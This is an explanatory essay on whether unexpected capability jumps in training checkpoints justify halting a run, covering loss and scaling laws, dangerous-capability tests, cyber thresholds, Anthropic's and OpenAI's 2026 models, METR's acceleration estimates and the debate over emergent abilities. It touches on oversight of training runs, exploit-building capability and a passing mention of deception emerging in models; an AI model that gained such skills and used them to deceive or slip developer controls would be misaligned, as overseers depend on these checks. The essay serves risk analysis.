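# Unexpected Capability Jumps in Training Checkpoints as Grounds for an Immediate Halt

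## Training checkpoints, capability tests and the argument for halting

Training a leading AI model takes weeks or months. During that time, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tests some of them on exam questions, programming problems and tasks relevant to public safety, such as finding flaws in software. Most checkpoints do a little better than the one before, by roughly the amount the developer expected. Occasionally one does far better, and the developer must decide whether to let training continue while it finds out why.

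### The two stages of training

Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in two main stages, and the first is pretraining. The developer gathers a very large body of text and code and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this for the next token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and argues that the other methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence this training produces.

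Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that at this stage a model learns, for example, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) gives a simpler account in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, in which a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and the later training gives it access to that knowledge.

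The difference between the stages matters for safety because a model in pretraining only predicts text, while a model in RL often runs code and uses tools, and so acts on computer systems before anyone has decided to release it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI counted RL runs on its leading models among its riskiest activities, because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

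A checkpoint is a copy of all the model's parameters, saved to disk at one moment in either stage. If the hardware fails, the developer can restart the run from the latest checkpoint. A checkpoint is also a working model that anyone with the file can run and test. Researchers use series of checkpoints to study how abilities develop. For example, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) evaluated intermediate checkpoints of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on next-token prediction, generating longer text and particular tasks.

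### Loss and the scaling law

The standard measure of progress in pretraining is loss, the model's average surprise at text that the developer kept out of the training data. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and note the probability p that it assigned to "chocolate". The surprise at that token is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows as p shrinks. Do the same for all n tokens of the held-out text and take the mean:

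L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens of a three-token text. The surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, the loss is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often treat loss and perplexity as the same measure because either can be calculated from the other, and "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

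OpenAI measured 13 of its base models (models as they stand after pretraining) on one fixed, held-out dataset from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the comparison for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. A different dataset, or a different way of cutting text into tokens, would have given different scores. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this makes losses hard to compare between companies. The problem mostly goes away within a single training run, because the text and the tokens stay the same.

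Loss is useful to developers because it is predictable. The standard formula, a scaling law, comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it sees in training. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, which is above zero because language is not fully predictable. For example, many different words can follow "I really like". A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. To estimate the constants E, A, B, a and b, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, record each model's final loss, and choose the values that best fit the results. They use a measure of error that keeps a few odd runs from dominating the fit.

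The exponents a and b determine how quickly the curve falls as parameters and data increase. If a were 0.3, each doubling of the number of parameters would multiply the term A/N^a by 2^−0.3, or about 0.81, removing about 19% of what was left. The curve therefore falls smoothly and flattens as it approaches E. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can use the formula to choose between a bigger model and more data before starting the main run. For the budget of an earlier model called Gopher, the fitted formula gave a best size of 40 billion parameters. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) showed that the same form also fits models of a different design.

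This version of the law describes the loss at the end of a run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had already set out simpler laws in which loss falls as a power of a single quantity, such as the number of training steps. A developer can draw such a curve for a run in progress and compare each checkpoint with it.

The forecast has two gaps. Pretraining loss, as Kaplan notes, does not depend on RL, so the formula gives no forecast for the RL stage. Loss is also an average over many tokens, whereas a downstream capability is performance on one particular task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how average loss can follow a smooth curve while some tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse. A run's loss can match the forecast exactly while its score on some task jumps.

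### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test evaluates skills that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts current tests into three kinds in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). In a relative assessment, testers run the new model on standard benchmarks and compare it with a model they have already judged safe. In a bottleneck assessment, they look for a specific skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and serious harm. For example, if novices fail at building biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the testers check whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. In a threat simulation, they act out a large part of an attack, using safe substitutes for the harmful steps, and compare how people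 perform with and without the model's help.

According to the Forum, automated benchmarks take days, and a bottleneck assessment of a model near a level of concern takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings call for more work. Threat simulations require so many people and resources that the Forum doubts developers can run them on every model. Elicitation, the use of prompts, tools or extra training to get a model to show all it can do, adds to the work. A half-trained checkpoint needs a lot of elicitation because a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions may fail a test on a subject it knows well.

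Developers measure loss often but test for dangerous capabilities only at intervals. Hu and colleagues represent a run as a chain of scores separated by amounts of compute, for instance an accuracy of 0.5, then one unit of training, then an accuracy of 0.6. This record doesn't show how the skill developed between tests, because a skill that grew evenly over the interval and one that appeared in its last hour would produce the same two scores. Unless the developer pauses training for the test, the model will also have changed by the time the result arrives.

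Developers turn test results into decisions by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which they must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level called "Critical" for cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many well-defended real-world critical systems. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

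OpenAI tested Astra, a model it had not yet released, against such a definition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must build attacks from known flaws. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it assembled 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the program far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI had announced only that it could not rule out Critical capability. On September 1, 25 days later, it announced that Astra met the threshold.

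### Halts, holds and other responses

A developer can respond to an alarming result in several ways, which public discussion often confuses. A halt stops further training immediately, with no date for resuming. A hold suspends training for a short, fixed period while the developer retests the surprising result. A limit on use lets training continue but restricts who may run the checkpoint, on which machines and with what tools. A refusal to release keeps the model from customers, but training and internal use may continue unchanged.

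Refusing release, limiting use, tightening security and stopping the run guard against different dangers. The Frontier Model Forum observes that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available, and refusing release addresses that. The Forum also lists risks that arise before release, including unexpected actions by the model inside the company and theft of its parameters by a skilled adversary during training. Refusing release does not address these, but limits on use and tighter security do. Only a halt or a hold prevents the run from producing a still more capable model. But the checkpoint that caused the alarm remains on disk, as easy to run or steal as before, so a halt without a limit on use would leave that danger in place.

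OpenAI tried most of these in August 2026 and used the words "pause" and "hold" for several of them. For two weeks it suspended RL training on its latest models intended for release, to strengthen its research systems and monitoring rather than to repeat a test. It also delayed its largest planned RL run with no announced end date, which is closer to a halt, and restarted it on August 28. It stopped only the work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Under its release plans, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities at first. Press reports differed on what the framework requires. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to pausing development at the Critical level, whereas Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a requirement to slow development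 until the right safeguards are in place.

It is technically possible to halt quickly. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI described a system that can cut off a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. A halted run can resume from its last checkpoint, so the developer loses time on very expensive computers but not the work already done.

### The argument in four premises

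The case for halting a run as soon as a checkpoint shows an unexpected jump rests on four premises:

1. The measured jump is real.
2. The jump shows that the developers' understanding of the run has failed.
3. The capability gained, or others likely to have come with it, could cause severe harm.
4. Continuing to train while investigating is riskier than stopping.

If all four hold, the developer should stop at once and investigate afterwards.

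Premise 1 concerns measurement. A score can rise because the model has become more capable, but also because testers changed the prompts or tools, test questions leaked into the training data, or the scoring method makes small improvements look large. "Jump" can mean a large gain over the previous checkpoint or a large gain over a forecast.

Premise 2 shifts the argument from the model to its developers. Before the test, they expected a different result, based on either a fitted curve or an informal guess. According to the premise, their error about a skill they measured is evidence that they may also be wrong about skills and tendencies they did not measure.

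Premise 3 concerns danger, and it has a direct and an indirect version. In the direct version, the jump is itself in a dangerous skill, such as building exploits. In the indirect version, the jump is in something harmless or useful, and the worry is about what else the model may have gained with it. OpenAI's announcement of August 7 reported significant advances in both programming and cybersecurity, and skill at one plausibly helps with the other. The indirect version depends more heavily on premise 2. A developer who has watched a checkpoint break into a hardened browser has reason for concern whether or not anybody predicted it. If the developer has only a surprising score in mathematics, nearly the whole case for danger depends on the claim that the developer's understanding has failed.

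Premise 4 is a comparison, so it can be true even when the chance of harm is small, provided the downsides of stopping are small enough. The risks of continuing come from a model that grows more capable while nobody can explain its last gain and that, in RL, is running code as it does so. The downsides of stopping are the delay, the idle hardware, and whatever rivals do in the meantime. The decision depends heavily on who has to make the case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run at the frontier. Under such a rule, a run stays stopped until someone can argue for its safety. If a run instead continues until someone can show a danger, the developer would have to do a good deal more training before knowing whether premises 1 and 3 were true, because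 the fuller tests take days or weeks.

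## What counts as an unexpected jump

People use "jump" for three different comparisons, and a model's performance can be remarkable in one but not the other two.

A jump between checkpoints is a gain within a single training run that is large relative to the amount of training done since the previous test. Suppose a model has been gaining about 2 points on a programming test with each unit of computing power, then gains 20 points with the next unit. The 20-point gain is a jump between checkpoints even if someone predicted it.

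A gain above forecast is the amount by which a checkpoint's score exceeds what the developer predicted for that run before the test. The previous checkpoint's score isn't part of the calculation.

A finished model is above trend if it scores higher than a line fitted to earlier models' scores would predict for its release date. Outsiders mostly argue about this comparison because they can see the scores of released models but seldom those of checkpoints.

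A gain above forecast most directly supports the second premise of the argument for halting, that the developers' understanding of the run has failed. A large gain over the previous checkpoint supports that premise only if the developers expected a small one.

### How large a surprise is

A gain of 15 points over a forecast may be alarming or trivial, depending on how accurate such forecasts usually are. The natural measure divides the gain by the usual error:

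z = (observed score − forecast score) / forecast error

The forecast error is the typical size of the same method's past misses on similar tests, and z is the current miss divided by that error. Suppose the developer forecast 30% and the checkpoint scored 45%. If the forecasts are usually off by about 5 points, z is 15/5, or 3. If they are usually off by about 15 points, z is 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a sound method would produce a z of 1 or more in about one test in six, and a z of 3 or more in about one in 740. Very large misses may be more common in practice than under a normal distribution, so a z of 3 or more probably occurs more often than that.

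A jump's z can overstate how unusual it is for two reasons. First, the test itself is noisy. A model that can solve 45% of all problems of some type will typically score about 5 points above or below that on a particular hundred of them. If the developer's 5-point error covered only the forecasting curve, the combined error is about 7 points (the square root of 5² + 5²), and z falls from 3 to 2.1. Second, running more tests makes a high z more likely by chance. At each checkpoint, a developer who runs 100 independent tests has about a 13% chance of seeing at least one z of 3 or more, even if nothing is wrong. A jump rule therefore has to fix in advance which tests count.

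The forecast also has to be on record. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an unusually clear example, although it concerns finished models. Cotra forecast METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 15 hours as the 20th percentile and 40 as the 80th. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

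The previous best model, from two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. That pace gives roughly six and a half hours for February, so the estimate for Opus 4.6 was nearly double the trend. But METR's 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and the trend value falls inside it. Cotra nevertheless concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, which was a reasonable judgement about where the trend was heading, with ten months of the year left. The single measurement could not have established it, though.

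### Where the definitions disagree

Four invented runs show how the definitions come apart. Each has four checkpoints, and the forecast error is 5 points throughout.

| Case | Scores at the four checkpoints | Forecast for the fourth | z at the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep gain that the developer forecast | 10, 12, 15, 45 | 44 | 0.2 |
| Slow gain that nobody forecast | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 15 | 5 |
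| Jump in a harmless skill | 10, 12, 15, 45 | 18 | 5.4 |
| Danger threshold of 40, reached on schedule | 25, 30, 35, 40 | 40 | 0 |

The first run contains an obvious jump between checkpoints. But suppose the developer taught the model to use a code editor between the third and fourth tests, and smaller models had gained about 30 points from the same training. The jump would then confirm that the developer understands the run. A rule based only on the difference between checkpoints would still halt the run. A steep gain can be dangerous even if someone forecast it, but the forecast gives the developer time to prepare safeguards.

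In the second run no step is bigger than the one before, so a developer who compares each checkpoint only with the previous one will never notice anything odd. If the forecasts for the second and third checkpoints were 12 and 13, z would already have been 1.6 and then 3.4 at those checkpoints. This is a strong reason to record a forecast for every test, not only for the end of the run.

In the third example run, the model's ability to solve chess puzzles improves suddenly. This counts as a jump under both definitions, and it suggests that the developer has misunderstood something. But nobody can do severe harm by solving chess puzzles, so the case for stopping depends on the indirect version of the third premise, that other abilities may have arrived along with this one. The developer can partly check this by running the dangerous-capability tests on the same checkpoint.

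The last run has no jump on either definition, but it is the only one that ends with a model at a dangerous level. A developer with a rule about jumps and no capability threshold would keep training. Neither kind of rule can replace the other, because a threshold concerns how capable the model is, while a jump concerns how well its developers can predict its capabilities.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the capabilities index

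Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company limited access to organizations that maintain important software, for defensive work. In the accompanying safety document, the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reported "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and tried to measure how far it departed from the trend.

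The tool was a capabilities index. A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, since early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score by item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts test-takers and questions on the same scale. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) the group set out the formula for a closely related index of mathematics tests:

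P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so two models can receive comparable scores even if they took different tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

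The formula also shows why the strongest models are hardest to measure. A model whose ability is four units above a question's difficulty has a 98% chance of answering correctly, and a model six units above has a 99.8% chance. The two would get nearly the same score on a test made up of such easy questions. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which made the model's score very uncertain.

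Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and tests connect the two sets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

To detect a change of pace, Anthropic plotted the AECI scores of its own models over time and kept only those that set a new high. It then chose a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divided:

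slope ratio = late slope / early slope

A ratio of 1 means scores are rising at the same pace as before, and a ratio of 2 means they are rising twice as fast. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models preceding Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The ratio of the late slope to the early slope varies widely with the choice of break. It is lowest with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, where the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, and highest with the break at Opus 4.6, where it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The early slope is nearly the same in both cases, but the late slope more than doubles because after Opus 4.6 it depends on only two models, released two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview one month later with the same score, that slope would have been about a third lower. The date used for Mythos Preview is also partly a matter of choice,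 since an early version was in use inside the company on February 24, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6.

The choice mattered because Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. A slope ratio of 1.86 is just below that pace and 4.3 is far above it. (The threshold also concerned the cause of the faster pace, which a slope cannot reveal.)

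Anthropic tested the ratio by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and found it relatively stable. It also recalculated the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Anthropic remained most unsure about which benchmarks to include, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look better or worse.

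### From index points to months

The distance above the line is easier to interpret than the slope ratio. Anthropic reported it in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. A line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview sits about 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at the earlier pace (5.8/13.6 = 0.43 years). With the slope of 15.5 from the Mythos card, it would be four and a half months. Opus 4.7 sits about 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month of progress, which Anthropic considered within the normal error.

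Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page lists a public ECI score of 157 for that model and 156 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. A gap of 5.8 points is large compared with that one-point difference, even allowing for the different benchmarks in the two indexes.

The z-score for 5.8 points depends heavily on the error used to calculate it. If earlier models typically fell within 1 point of the line, the z-score is nearly 6. If the full uncertainty, including the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's own score, is 3 points, it is about 2. A z-score of 2 would still be notable, but eight earlier models are too few to estimate the usual scatter very precisely.

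An index also averages over skills, and Anthropic was worried about cyberattack in particular. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Most of them measure exploit development, which is turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap slightly, but both are entirely above zero.

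The evidence about finding flaws is much weaker than the evidence about exploiting them, where the model was well above trend. Models had nearly mastered every suitable benchmark, so Epoch AI counted serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations. The count exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, and the spike coincided with Mythos Preview's arrival. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to this work, and a better-funded search finds more flaws even if the model doing the searching is no better. In curl, heavily audited software that earlier AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the improvement in finding flaws came from the model.

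The same analysis includes a rare comparison of two versions of one model during its development. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview whose cyber skills were very close to those of GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. This difference explains some of the public disagreement over whether the model was a leap. It may also have been a jump between checkpoints, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing how much training separated the two versions.

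Early signs in training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was concerned enough to arrange, for the first time, a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use.

### Competing explanations for the gap

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without much help from the AI models of the time. The company called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details were commercially sensitive.

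Anthropic's other reasons concerned whether AI was already driving the acceleration. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work of earlier models, so it cannot measure what Mythos Preview contributes to research. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments, and Anthropic estimated that the model less than doubled the overall rate of progress. When Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major discoveries on its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind.

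In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz argued that Mythos Preview was above trend because it could make use of its larger size. He saw support for this in the next release, Opus 4.7, which landed almost exactly on the old trend line. If a general improvement in method had lifted every model Anthropic trained, we would expect Opus 4.7 to be above trend too. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because Opus 4.7 may have been too far along in training to benefit, or the improvement may have worked best in large models. Size and human research could also both have contributed, since training a larger model well can take research.

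Unlike the other explanations, the shortage of hard benchmarks suggests that the gap may be partly a measurement error. But the shortage widens the uncertainty in both directions, so the true gap could as easily be larger than 5.8 points as smaller. Epoch AI's cyber index also included newer exploit benchmarks with ample room for higher scores. These were among the tests that separated Mythos Preview most clearly from GPT-5.5, which shows that the gap was real at least for exploit development.

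These explanations have different consequences for a developer deciding whether to halt a run. If a model improved because it is larger, its developers could in principle have forecast the gain. If the gain came from a research advance, the people who made the advance know about it, but they may have little past data on how it affects particular skills. If the apparent gain is a measurement error, the developer needs better tests.

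### When the trend itself bends

All of this assumes the old trend will continue, but trends in AI have changed slope before. Epoch AI looked for such a change in the public index from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected lines at each of 5,000 possible breakpoints, and the fit with the smallest squared errors put the break at April 8, 2024. The best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85 with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. In 2,000 random resamples of the data, the two connected lines fit better than a single straight line 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the criterion. The date of the break was less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

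Anyone still forecasting from the old trend line would have seen the frontier rise above it by about 7 points a year. After ten months, a model exactly on the new trend would have been about 6 points above the old one, a gap similar in size to Mythos Preview's on Anthropic's scale, even though no single model had jumped. This is another case of a slow gain that nobody forecast, spread over several models instead of several checkpoints.

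The bend coincided with reasoning models, which developers train with more reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, testing each curve by how well it predicted later models. The ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index had all accelerated. For these three, the best fit gave reasoning models a one-off gain plus a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Because a trend can bend for only some skills, an index made mostly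 of those skills will make the change look more general than it is.

Time horizons are also growing faster. METR's updated estimates for 2026 had them growing about tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with a little less than fourfold a year at the long-run pace Cotra had used in January. After a year, a model exactly on the new trend would have a horizon more than two and a half times as long as the old pace implied. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

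The size of a jump in time horizon also depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which a point always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Calling one model a big leap and another a small step requires such a scale. The argument applies to the ECI too. It is a weaker objection to z, which compares a miss with other misses on the same test, provided that the earlier misses were at a similar level of difficulty.

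The growth rate of time horizons across many models is more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between two models' horizons. But noise that affects only one of the two models changes the apparent jump between them, and this noise averages out only across many models.

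### Whether Mythos Preview was a step or a bend

In April 2026, Mythos Preview could have been a one-time jump, after which progress would return to its earlier rate, or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic said it did not know whether the change would continue. A single point above the trend line is consistent with either possibility, and Opus 4.7 made the one-time jump look more likely.

By November the evidence favoured a bend, meaning a lasting change in pace, over a single step. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. They found that AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points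 out that someone looking only at the public models could still have argued that there was one step at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The results from the internal models made that position untenable. They also weakened the case for model size as the only cause, since size explains a single step well but is a poor explanation for a pace that stays high.

The estimate is less secure than its interval suggests. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account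 of how it built Mythos Preview. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and judged that Anthropic had passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A year of progress at about twice the earlier pace would be enough to pass that threshold, without any single dramatic jump.

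Nearly all of these figures compare finished models, which differ in size, data and design and are released on dates that companies partly choose. Two checkpoints from one run, by contrast, share a design and are separated by a known amount of training. A developer can use a slope of 13.6 points a year to estimate roughly what the next model should score on release, but not what a checkpoint halfway through the run should score or how much a model normally gains between tests. To judge whether a checkpoint has jumped, the developer needs records of earlier runs, tested at similar intervals with the same prompts and tools.

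## Whether sudden gains come from the choice of metric

Even when a developer has good records of earlier runs, a jump can come mainly from how a test scores answers. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, a model can improve for a long time without gaining a point, then gain many points from a little further improvement. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the sudden gains in language models this explains. Most of them compared finished models of different sizes rather than checkpoints from one run, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

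### Abilities that small models lack

The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concluded that extrapolating the smaller models' scores is not enough to predict such an ability. On a graph of score against computing power, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises sharply.

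One example is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, in which models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but their scores rose only at 68 billion, so the threshold depends on more than size. A later Google model, PaLM, scored above chance at 62 billion parameters on 14 BIG-Bench tasks that larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had failed, possibly because of better training data.

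A flat curve can also mislead experts about what is possible. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without such a redesign.

Jason Wei, the paper's first author, then compiled a longer list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models* (2022). It contains 67 BIG-Bench tasks and 51 subjects from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, including computer security and virology. Seven more abilities come from individual papers, and the last twelve are prompting methods, such as asking the model to write out its reasoning, that help only large models.

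Wei and colleagues warned that risks might emerge in the same way, such as inadvertent deception and the production of harmful content. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, journalists and members of Congress also discussed emergent capabilities, often with some confusion about what the term meant. In the study of complex systems, "emergence" describes a whole that nobody can explain from its parts alone. For language models, it came to mean an ability that appears without warning as models grow, which is the meaning relevant to halting a run.

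### The per-token argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the sharp turn often comes from the metric, the rule that converts a model's output into a score. They begin with a loss that falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

L(N) = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

By the definition of loss, the probability of the correct token then rises smoothly too:

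p(N) = e^(−L(N))

Now suppose a correct answer is K tokens long. An exact-match metric gives a point only if every token is right. If errors at different tokens are independent, the expected score is about

accuracy ≈ p^K

Token edit distance instead counts how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its expected value is about

edit distance ≈ K × (1 − p)

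For a five-token answer, raising p, the probability of getting each token right, from 0.3 to 0.6 raises accuracy from 0.2% to 8%. Raising p to 0.9 then raises accuracy to 59%. Edit distance falls by 1.5 tokens both times. The same answers therefore show a sudden ability when plotted by accuracy and steady progress when plotted by edit distance. This calculation treats errors at different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is only an approximation, but the resulting curves closely resemble the published ones.

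Small tests make the effect worse. A model with a true accuracy of 0.2% will get every question wrong on a hundred-question test about four times in five, and so seem to have no ability. A gradual rise between two model sizes also looks like a leap if nobody has trained a model of a size in between.

Multiple-choice scoring is also abrupt, even though each question has only one answer to get right. The model gets the point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If the most probable wrong option stays at 30%, the model gets no credit as the correct option rises from 10% to 29%, then full credit at 31%. The smooth alternative is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

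### Changing the metric and keeping the answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, after seeing two worked examples. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar sharp rise, but when the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily with size.

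They then generated many more problems and found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. As answers grew longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly linearly, as the two formulas predict. This is strong evidence about arithmetic, because only the scoring and the number of questions changed. It is weaker evidence of how smooth the progress was, because the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26, and four data points cannot rule out a bend in the curve between them.

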